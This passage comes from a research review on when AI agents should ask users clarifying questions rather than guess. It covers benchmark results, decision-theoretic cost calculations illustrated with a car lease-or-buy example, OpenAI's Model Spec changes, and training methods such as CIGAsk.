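Agents in AM-Bench received no reply when they asked a question. To estimate how replies might have affected success, Huang and colleagues took each run that contained a question and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. If an agent asked a question and failed, but had succeeded in two of its three runs with complete instructions, the failed run counts as two-thirds of a success. The success rate then rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, and from 25.0% to 31.6% when it is ambiguous.

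This method assumes that any question brings back all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start, so it doesn't test what happens when a user answers. An agent that asks only about the file format gets credit as if it had also learned the goal. The method also erases earlier mistakes, because an agent that opens a forbidden file and then asks a question gets the record of a different run, in which it may never have opened the file.

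The estimate still shows how few failures the agents' questions could have prevented. Of the failed runs that complete information could have fixed, agents asked questions in 37.0% when the goal was missing, 12.7% when the goal was ambiguous, and 4.2% when constraints were missing.

### When a user does answer

Other benchmarks include a simulated user who can answer the agent's questions. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has 516 tasks in nine simulated apps for things like shopping, email and music. In one task, the user wants to send a friend "a workout-related note", but two notes fit that description, one with a workout plan and one about motivation. The simulated user knows which note is right but says so only if the agent asks.

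GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38.2% of the tasks with this kind of gap. Its success rate fell to 24.5% when the simulated user refused to answer and rose to 83.3% when the prompt included the missing information from the start. Most of the difficulty therefore came from getting that information, not from using the apps.

In the same results, most of GPT-5.5's failures came in tasks where it never asked the question it needed to ask. Each task required one particular question and counted as a success only if the agent asked it. GPT-5.5 asked it in 51.0% of the tasks and succeeded in 38.2%, or about three-quarters of those in which it asked. That is not far below the 83.3% it reached with the answer in the prompt, although the tasks in which it asked may have been easier. In the other half it never asked, even though its instructions told it to ask for help instead of making assumptions. Agents that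 did ask sometimes failed because they asked too vaguely to get a useful reply, or because they got the right answer but then forgot part of the original request.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from longer tasks in three existing benchmarks, then gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows the average share of tasks that models completed at least once in three attempts.

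| Benchmark | Complete instructions | Information removed | Information removed, user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using many tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Having a user available recovered a little over half of the loss on MCP-Atlas, but only about a fifth on TheAgentCompany and about a third on SWE-Bench Pro. The last two figures are rough because those tests include several altered versions of some tasks.

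The share of attempts in which agents asked a clarifying question ranged from 0% for Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro to 97% for GPT-5.2 on MCP-Atlas. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11%, and its success rate stayed at 79%. Frequent questions helped less on TheAgentCompany, where GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts but gained only 6.5 points. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that chose its questions better could handle more of the ambiguous requests in the paper's benchmark, ClarifyBench, while asking fewer questions.

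### Which gaps agents notice

Agents generally ask too few clarifying questions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found the same bias in ordinary conversation, in all ten models tested. But agents ask about some kinds of unclear instructions much more often than others. In AM-Bench, they were more than twice as likely to ask about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one.

| What was unclear | Asked when it was ambiguous | Asked when it was missing |
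|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% |

An agent with no goal has nothing to work toward. If the goal is ambiguous, the agent can use any of several tools to finish something without treating the goal as unclear. If the constraints are unclear, it can finish the whole task, so it has even less reason to stop.

Similarly, in AppWorld-UL, agents that worked by writing code asked 72% to 81% of the necessary questions when a task was impossible as stated, but only 43% to 62% when the wording left a choice open. The app returns an error if the agent tries to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist, but when the user has two workout notes, the agent can attach either one without an error.

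Vague wording can also hide the fact that information is missing. Pu and colleagues compared ways of removing information from office tasks. For example, they took an instruction to shade some cells sky blue and either deleted the color or changed it to "a specific shade of blue". Gemini 3 Flash completed 29.6% of tasks after a deletion and 19.2% after a vague replacement. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents recognize missing information more easily after a deletion, and guess confidently when given a vague phrase. The comparison measured success but not how often agents asked questions, so it doesn't test that explanation. In AM-Bench, by contrast, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. It is unsettled which does more harm, but agents ask less often about an ambiguous goal than about a missing one.

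In UnderSpecBench, agents asked for clarification more often at each step as the object became vaguer, but the pattern was less regular for the action. Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs when the action was clearest, then 33.9%, 63.1% and finally 49.6% when it was vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can see several candidate branches and ask which one the user means, whereas a very vague action gives it nothing definite to ask about. That may account for the drop at the end, though the agent still asked more often at the vaguest level than at the clearest. The rate varied much less with the reach of a mistake, from 42.0% of runs when a mistake would stay contained to 47.1% when it would spread.

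These tendencies vary widely with the model and the harness. In AM-Bench, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek's larger model asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw.

Agents are most likely to notice a gap in their instructions when it stops them, as a missing goal or an error does, or when they can see several objects to choose from. They tend to overlook gaps that still let them act, including a second possible meaning of the request, an unstated limit, and how much a mistake could affect.

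"Get me A417" probably belongs there too, because the customer has named the car and both contract tools will accept it. On this evidence, an agent would be more likely to ask which car the customer means by "Lease me a hatchback", where it can see several hatchbacks, than to ask whether "Get me A417" means lease or buy.

None of these benchmarks tests that prediction directly. Pu and colleagues left out requests with several valid readings. Suri and colleagues mention one such request, "cancel my subscription", which could mean pausing it or ending it for good. But they define ClarifyBench's ambiguous requests as ones with missing or unclear arguments. An agent can often spot a missing argument by looking for an empty required field, but that check doesn't help it choose between two separate tools, because no field is left empty.

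## When asking is worth the interruption

When a customer writes "Get me A417", asking which contract they mean would keep the agent from guessing wrong, but it takes up the customer's time and delays the deal. Whether to ask depends on how likely a wrong guess is, how much harm it would do, and how disruptive the question would be.

### The decision rule

Suppose a request has two possible readings, and the agent gives the likelier one a probability of *p*. If acting on that reading when it is wrong causes a loss of *L*, the expected loss from acting without asking is (1 − *p*)*L*. If interrupting the user causes a loss of *c* and the answer shows which reading is right, the agent should ask when (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

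Under the same rule, an agent should ask when *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*, so 1 − *c*/*L* is the confidence it needs before it acts. If a question costs $5, the agent needs 99.875% confidence when a mistake costs $4,000, but only 75% when a mistake costs $20. If a mistake costs $8 and there are two possible readings, the agent should never ask, because the likelier reading has a probability of at least 50% and the expected loss from acting on it is at most $4.

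The calculation is slightly longer for leasing and buying because the two mistakes have different costs. We assumed earlier that an unwanted purchase costs $4,000 and an unwanted lease costs $2,000.

| Probability that the customer wants to buy | Expected loss from buying | Expected loss from leasing | Cheaper guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 | Lease |
| 60% | $1,600 | $1,200 | Lease |
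| 66.7% | $1,333 | $1,333 | Equal |
| 80% | $800 | $1,600 | Buy |
| 95% | $200 | $1,900 | Buy |
| 99.9% | $4 | $1,998 | Buy |

At 60%, the customer probably wants to buy, but leasing is the cheaper guess on average. If *b* is the probability that the customer wants to buy, purchasing is the cheaper guess only when (1 − *b*) × $4,000 is less than *b* × $2,000, so *b* must exceed two-thirds. Asking a $5 question costs less on average than either guess in every row except the last.

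When the losses from wrong guesses differ, the agent should compare the cost of asking with the lowest expected loss among its guesses, even if another guess is more likely to be right. Suppose asking costs $1,300 because A417 might sell before the customer replies. If there is a 60% chance that the customer wants to buy, buying has an expected loss of $1,600 and leasing has an expected loss of $1,200. Asking is therefore better than buying but worse than leasing, so the agent should lease without asking.

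Under this rule, asking can also be worthwhile when the answer is nearly always the same. With the earlier mix of 95 customers who want to buy and five who want to lease, asking everyone costs $500, while always buying costs $20,000.

### What the agent has to know

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the readings it considers 90% likely are right. An overconfident agent might be 99.9% sure that a customer wants to buy when it is right only 90% of the time. It would calculate an expected loss of $4 and skip the $5 question, although the true expected loss is $400. A language model's own probabilities are unreliable for this calculation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that typos and text length often affect these probabilities, even when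 the meaning stays the same.

The agent also has to know how much harm a mistake would do. A tool description may explain that `purchase_vehicle` writes a contract without mentioning what it costs to cancel one. Agents may give this harm too little weight even when the prompt contains a clue, since those in UnderSpecBench acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to a shared system as when it would not.

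When an agent asks a customer to choose between possible meanings, the correct one must be among the options. If the customer only wants to borrow A417 for a weekend test drive, both options in "Would you like to lease or buy it?" are wrong, and the customer may pick the one that sounds closer. "What would you like to do with A417?" takes more effort to answer but could reveal a meaning the agent had missed.

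Finally, the user has to answer correctly. Suppose 95% of customers want to buy, but one in ten answers wrongly, perhaps because the question is confusing. Of 1,000 customers, 950 want to buy, and 95 of those say "lease". The other 50 want to lease, and 45 of them say so. Of the 140 who say "lease", about 68% want to buy. That is just over two-thirds, so buying is still the better guess. Neither answer should change what the agent does, so the agent would need a clearer question for asking to be useful.

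None of this helps an agent that has collapsed the two readings into one. An agent that treats "lease" and "buy" as the same instruction assigns 100% probability to one reading, calculates an expected loss of zero and never asks. The rule works only when the agent already recognizes its doubt. A signal from outside the agent's stated reasoning might help, such as a small gap between two tools' similarity scores, though that gap was an unreliable warning in some models.

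### Estimating what an answer is worth

The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if you learn something before making it. At 60% confidence, a reliable answer about A417 is worth $1,200, the expected loss from acting on the best guess. The idea comes from 1960s decision theory, and several researchers applied it to language-model agents in 2026. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose weighing the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it demands of the user. They criticize the usual alternative, a fixed confidence threshold, because it needs tuning for each task. A fixed threshold also ignores the stakes, so an agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 90% would ask a customer about the color of the floor mats at 89% but buy a $30,000 car without asking at 91%.

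Another common method picks the question that removes the most uncertainty, which can lead an agent to ask about trivial things. Uncertainty is often measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a customer is equally likely to prefer any of eight email greetings, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A choice between a purchase contract and a lease, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, has only 0.97 bits. The agent would therefore ask about the greeting, even though a method based on losses would have it ask about the contract.

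Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent called REVOIR that estimates the value of a question before asking it:

1. A language model lists possible intentions behind the request and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. The model proposes questions and simulates how a user with each intention would answer.
3. For each simulated answer, the agent updates its scores, picks an action and estimates how well that action would serve the user.
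4. The agent asks the best question only if the expected result, minus the cost of the question and answer, beats that of acting immediately.

In tests on ADAPT, a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects, REVOIR had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, so the examples account for part of its lead.

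The researchers also used ambiguous factual questions to compare conversations that ended with the agent's first answer to ones in which the user could correct it. When users could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose for the other methods. A wrong answer to a factual question does the user little harm beyond the time it takes to object. By the same reasoning, the dealer's agent could draft a lease without asking, since the customer can reject a draft for free, but it should ask before signing.

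More reasoning did not make up for the lack of this calculation. Ordinary agents running on GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when they reasoned at more than low effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the agents used the extra reasoning to improve the answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

The tests provide less evidence about expensive mistakes. The kitchen tasks didn't involve any, such as errors in contracts, and the researchers chose the tiny penalty for asking a question. In the main test with factual questions, an agent's question carried no penalty if it had fewer than 100 words, and a user's reply carried none if it had fewer than 50. These penalties account for reading and typing but not for the interruption. REVOIR also plans only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with another. All the users were simulated.

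### Asking the user or looking it up

An agent can resolve some doubts without asking the user. If a customer wants to lease "the blue hatchback", a stock lookup may show that the dealer has only one. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that asks a customer for a ticket number it could have looked up. Another agent looks up every available flight but never asks what the customer meant by a "later" one, and books the wrong flight.

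Li and colleagues sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench's customer-service conversations by where the missing information lay. It was in the environment, such as in a booking record or company policy, in 89.1% of steps and with the user in 10.9%. This suggests that an agent that asks the user whenever it is unsure will ask many needless questions. But the count weights every step equally, and uncertainty about whether to lease or buy could matter more than many lookups.

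The PROUR system decides whether to act, ask the user or check the records. It writes five interpretations of the user's goal and estimates which tool call should come next under each. If the interpretations call for different actions, it asks the user. If they agree but the next action is still uncertain, it checks the records with tools that can't change anything. Otherwise it acts.

PROUR splits the total uncertainty about the next action into the disagreement between interpretations and the average uncertainty within each one. Suppose "Get me A417" has two equally likely interpretations, one leading to `lease_vehicle` and the other to `purchase_vehicle`. The disagreement is 1 bit and no other uncertainty remains, so the agent should ask. For "Lease me A417 if I qualify", both interpretations might give equal chances to signing the lease and declining it. The disagreement is then zero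 and the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, so the agent should check the customer's credit record.

The table shows the results on τ-bench with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent. A step is an action, a question or a check.

| Method | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 16.8% | 18.0% | 28.9 |
| May also ask the user | 24.3% | 26.0% | 23.2 |
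| May also check the environment | 15.7% | 30.0% | 30.7 |
| Chooses between asking and checking | 27.0% | 29.3% | 21.3 |

Checking alone helped with airline tasks but not with retail ones. Choosing between checking and asking gave the best average, although its lead over asking alone was only about three of the 115 retail tasks and two of the 50 airline tasks. With PROUR, the average for a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rose from 37.1% to 48.2%. Leading models complete over 90% of the retail tasks, so they have less to gain on this test.

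PROUR resolves doubts about the goal before it checks anything, because the right thing to look up may depend on what the user wants. For the dealer, checking first would sometimes take less effort. If the customer applied for a lease on A417 yesterday, a quick lookup would find the application. That may shift the probabilities enough to make the question shorter or unnecessary, though it can't prove that the customer still wants a lease.

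PROUR also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. It asks a question when disagreement passes a fixed threshold, which Li and colleagues set using 240 labeled steps from retail tasks. An equal split would therefore trigger a question whether the choice was between two greetings or two contracts.

### Early and late questions

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. They took 84 task versions from the LHAW study, each with some information removed, and stopped the agents from asking questions. Instead, a simulated user volunteered the missing information after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model typically needed with complete instructions. The message began with a phrase such as "By the way, I should have mentioned...". In other runs, the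 agent had the information from the start or never received it. The study included more than 6,000 runs in total.

The table shows the share of cases in which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts. "Goal" means the instructions left out what the agent should produce, and "input" means they left out which data to use.

| When the information arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
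|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| At 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| At 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| At 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| At 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| At 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many tools, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 30%, most of the benefit was gone. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, possibly because agents can discover some of it by exploring.

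Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their figures don't support this as a general rule. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair, all four kinds of information they tested were still better than no information when they arrived 90% of the way through the task. Some of those tasks needed only one action, however, so all five of the times tested were the same moment, which makes late information look better than it was. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, agents failed so often even with complete instructions that timing made little visible difference. The groups are also small. The MCP-Atlas goal figures, for example, come from 18 combinations of task and model.

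Their explanation is that an agent commits itself gradually. If *C* is the share of its actions so far that depended on the missing information, an answer can keep at most a fraction 1 − *C* of its original value. This fits work such as building a report, where each wrong step wastes a little more effort, but the limit is loose for contracts. The dealer's agent might make 19 harmless lookups and then sign a purchase. Only one action in 20 depended on the customer's choice, so by the formula an answer could still keep up to 95% of its value, even though the contract is already signed. For such tasks, the agent should ask before the first hard-to-undo action that depends on the answer. If it can check the customer's file before then, it may not need to ask.

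In another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks, the agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but 52% isn't obviously too high, because every task had information missing. GPT-5.2's success rate of 3%, compared with 11% for Claude, is a better argument for the label. But the models differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't show that the extra questions did harm.

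### The case against frequent questions

People use agents to save effort, and an agent that asks about every uncertain detail leaves them with much of the work. Many of those questions are also unnecessary. On ADAPT, the version of REVOIR without examples satisfied about as many preferences as an agent that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how many came before it. Suppose a customer's agent faces 40 unclear choices a day, one about a contract and the rest about things like greetings and file names. At $5 each, asking about all of them costs $200 a day. The larger danger is that the customer starts answering without reading. If that pushes the share of wrong answers to one in ten, the question about A417 can become worthless, as in the calculation above. The agent therefore has a reason to guess on minor choices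 like the greeting, so that the customer is more likely to read the contract question carefully.

Evidence on this burden is thin. Gulati and colleagues cite research on interruptions at work, in which Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their task, and Mark and colleagues (2008) measured the burden of recovering from one. Those studies predate language-model agents. The recent tests of when agents should ask used simulated users, who don't tire and can answer every question with equal care. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did test REVOIR with an inattentive simulated user, but they regard tests with real people as an important next step. Without such tests, the $5 in the lease/buy example is a guess and could be far too low for a busy customer.

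When the possible loss is large, the guess can be far off without changing the decision. At 60%, the agent should ask about the contract even if the question costs $1,000. The burden of asking is a much stronger argument against questions about small things, which are probably most of the questions an agent could ask.

### Written norms for models

Developers also tell their models when to ask. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, included the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI instructed the assistant to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This resembles the decision rule, but it does not specify how much doubt or how large a loss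 justifies a question.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. At the dealer, ten years of leases would be evidence of what the person wants.

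In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions of the Spec. By his account, the new text tells the model that when a request is ambiguous, it should cover all the possibilities where it can. The model should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. An agent can cover all the possibilities in a written answer but not when signing a contract. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which is a reason to let the customer choose even when the agent has a good guess.

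In the new version of the Spec, users can explicitly override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, the unintended results of a model's actions. The instruction used to be a root-level principle, the highest level in the Spec, and is now a user-level one. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already permit. Under a separate root-level rule, the model must treat side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent that suspects the dealership is a simulation should therefore still treat an unwanted contract as real.

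Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks the October update may have widened the difference. Each approach has a weakness in deciding when an agent should ask. A rule such as "ask before signing a contract" is easy to test, but an agent following it may miss a button that accepts a contract without calling it one. An agent relying on careful character might notice the button, but it is harder to specify how much doubt should make it stop.

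Neither kind of document guarantees the behavior it describes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A dealer has to test an agent to know whether it will ask before it signs.

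## Training agents to ask

Whether a model asks or guesses depends partly on how its developers trained it. It can learn to guess during either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce the responses in example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

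### Why ordinary training can discourage questions

A model can learn to ask clarifying questions from example conversations only if the people in them ask such questions. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person tells another what to build out of blocks. When the wording was ambiguous, the builders rarely asked about it directly and tended to act on an assumption. Some of the misunderstandings came up again later. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not count the questions in any model's training data, and the builders may have asked less because a misplaced block is easy to move. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that developers mainly train models to answer questions and give them little guidance on when to ask one.

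In reinforcement learning, developers often base the reward on people's preferences between possible replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this discourages models from asking questions. They suggest that an annotator who sees only the next reply may prefer a complete answer, even one based on a guess, to a question whose benefit comes later.

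*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognize an ambiguous question when a researcher asks them to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it. The paper calls for training that rewards questions and expressions of doubt as well as accurate answers. *Ask or Assume* describes current coding agents as largely optimized to work on their own. It changed the harness so that a separate agent looked for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system completed 69.4% of a set of underspecified coding tasks, significantly more than a single agent did. Models may therefore already have some of the ability to ask, which training would have to bring out.

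### Learning from what happens after the question

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé III, 2018) ranked questions about a written post by how useful the answers were likely to be. It calculated the value of a question *q* about a post *p* by summing P(*a* | *p*, *q*) × U(*p* + *a*) over the possible answers *a*, where U measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. The method did not decide whether to ask a question at all.

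By 2024, language models could play the user, so researchers could train a model on what happened after it asked. According to Zhang, Knox and Choi, a method called STaR-GATE used simulated users to filter out poor questions and fine-tuned a model on the rest. Their own method compares a question with a direct answer in four steps:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
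2. Simulated users who mean different things by the same request reply to each question.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
4. The response that gets the most users the answer they expected wins. In a tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

They tested it on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a system misses expected answers or adds wrong ones.

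| Training method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, learned from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, plus preferences about single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, plus preferences based on the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Preferences about single replies poorly predicted which questions were useful. This supports part of the suspicion about ordinary training. But every response compared was a question, so the result doesn't show that such preferences make a model answer when it should ask.

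The researchers also trained a version that could choose between asking and answering, but it learned less about when to ask than about what to ask. With Llama 2, it asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, barely better than the 52.1% for choosing at random. It did better at answering directly when its answer would have been right, with 61.9% against 55.4%.

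### CIGAsk

CIGAsk uses separate rewards for these two skills. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) developed it in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* for answering questions about tables and texts, not for calling tools. In one of their examples, a user asked, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?", got no new information and gave a wrong total. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and got the right figure.

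The reward for how to ask measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

gain = ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

The probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. The method limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3. In the invented example below, a customer who wants a lease has typed "Get me A417", and the fixed copy initially gives "lease" a probability of 40%.

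| Agent's question | Customer's reply | Probability of "lease" after the reply | Gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Would you like to lease it or buy it?" | "Lease it." | 95% | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| "Can you tell me more?" | "What do you need to know?" | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| "Might you want to own it one day?" | "Maybe." | 30% | −0.29 | −0.09 |

The vague question earns nothing because the reply leaves the probability unchanged. This reward can't teach a model to start asking, however, since an attempt without a question has no gain to measure. The reward for when to ask fills that gap by using labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear:

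- If the request is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking.
- If the request is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking.

The model also earns a score for its final answer. It makes five attempts at each request, and training favors those that score above the average of the five. The final score and the bonus for when to ask affect the whole attempt, while the gain from a reply affects only the question that produced it.

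### What CIGAsk learned

Li, Wu and Meng trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, using GPT-4o to simulate the user. Their main dataset, PACIFIC, has 15,087 training examples and 1,952 test examples about financial tables and text. About 16% of its questions are ambiguous. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the final answer matches the correct one.

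| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, 7B | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first, 7B | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt lets it choose, 7B | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuning only, 7B | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk, 3B | 0.673 | 53.9% | 17.9% |
| CIGAsk, 7B | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned model had learned from about 1,300 conversations with clarifying questions but never asked one in the test. A shortage of examples therefore does not fully explain why models fail to ask.

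CIGAsk also beat fine-tuning alone on samples of 500 questions from two other datasets, after separate training on each. On questions about passages of text, the 7B model scored 0.724, compared with 0.638 for fine-tuning alone. On AmbigNQ, a set of mostly ambiguous factual questions, it got 51.1% exactly right, compared with 10.9%. The reported scores for two earlier training methods, ACT and SGP, on PACIFIC were 0.681 and 0.726, with other models. When Li, Wu and Meng applied CIGAsk to those models, it scored 0.709 and 0.774 respectively, though the test procedures were not identical.

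The paper reports how often the model asked but not how many questions it asked per conversation, which could be up to three. Clear requests are so common that asking about 26.0% of them leads to many unnecessary questions. If 16% of requests are ambiguous, the 7B model asks for clarification on roughly 14 ambiguous requests and 22 clear ones out of every 100, so about three-fifths of the conversations in which it asks didn't need a question. The version built on Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on only 3.1% of clear requests, which lowers that share to about one-sixth.

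Removing each reward in turn shows what it contributed to the 7B model:

| Version | Answer score | Answer score when it asked | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No reward for how to ask | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

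When trained without the reward for when to ask, the model missed most of the ambiguous requests. That reward also affected how well the model asked, since removing it roughly doubled the share of questions that failed, for example because the model answered its own question without waiting for the user. When trained without the reward for how to ask, the model still asked often but answered less accurately afterward.

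Using the frozen copy to measure gains mattered even more. When the model in training measured its own gains instead, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. Li, Wu and Meng attribute this to the measure shifting as the model changes.

These figures come from one training run per version, so some of the differences may be chance. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score to about 0.70, below the 0.736 the model reached with no bonus, and it is hard to see why a small bonus would be worse than none.

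### Asking about a hidden goal

Deng and colleagues trained a small, separate model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of a tool-calling agent, which is left unchanged. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier reads the conversation and the result, then either asks the user a question or stays silent.

In training, a written statement of the user's full goal is available for scoring but hidden from the agent and the clarifier's questions. The reward is the change in the average log-probability of the goal's tokens once the question and reply are added:

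R = (1/L) × [ln P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − ln P(goal | conversation)]

L is the number of tokens in the goal. An agent that stays silent earns zero, so a question is worth asking only if it makes the goal more predictable.

In their example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray leather ones in size 10 and settle the difference with a particular gift card. The average log-probability of this goal starts at −3.26. If the clarifier asks whether the customer still wants the gray sneakers, the customer says yes, and the average falls slightly to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. If the clarifier instead asks for the payment method, the customer gives the gift card's number and the average rises to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, which means the goal's tokens are about 1.9 times as probable on average.

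By Bayes' theorem, the expression in brackets equals ln [P(reply | goal, question, conversation) / P(reply | question, conversation)]. A reply is informative if a customer with this goal is much more likely to give it than a customer whose goal is unknown. Few customers would name that gift card, so naming it is more informative than confirming the gray sneakers, which nearly any customer would do at that point.

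The clarifier, Qwen3-1.7B, learned from 2,676 steps in 500 retail conversations from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and generated eight responses at each step. The test used 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The training included no airline conversations. The agent in this table is Qwen3-8B.

| Clarifier | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task | Total steps |
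|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 | 28.1 |
| Trained on a judge model's ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 | 29.6 |
| Trained without subtracting the earlier probability | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 | 29.2 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 25.1 |
| None, but the user states the full goal at the start | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0 | 22.3 |

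With the clarifier, the agent completed about two more retail tasks and one or two more airline tasks than without it. Even a user who explained everything at the start barely helped this weak agent, so a clarifier could do little to improve it. The drop in questions is clearer, from 4.2 to 1.3 per task.

The result for the version that skips the subtraction is hard to interpret. At each step, the earlier probability is the same for all eight responses, so subtracting it can't change which question scores best. It could only change how a question compares with silence. The drop may come from how that version scored silence, or from chance.

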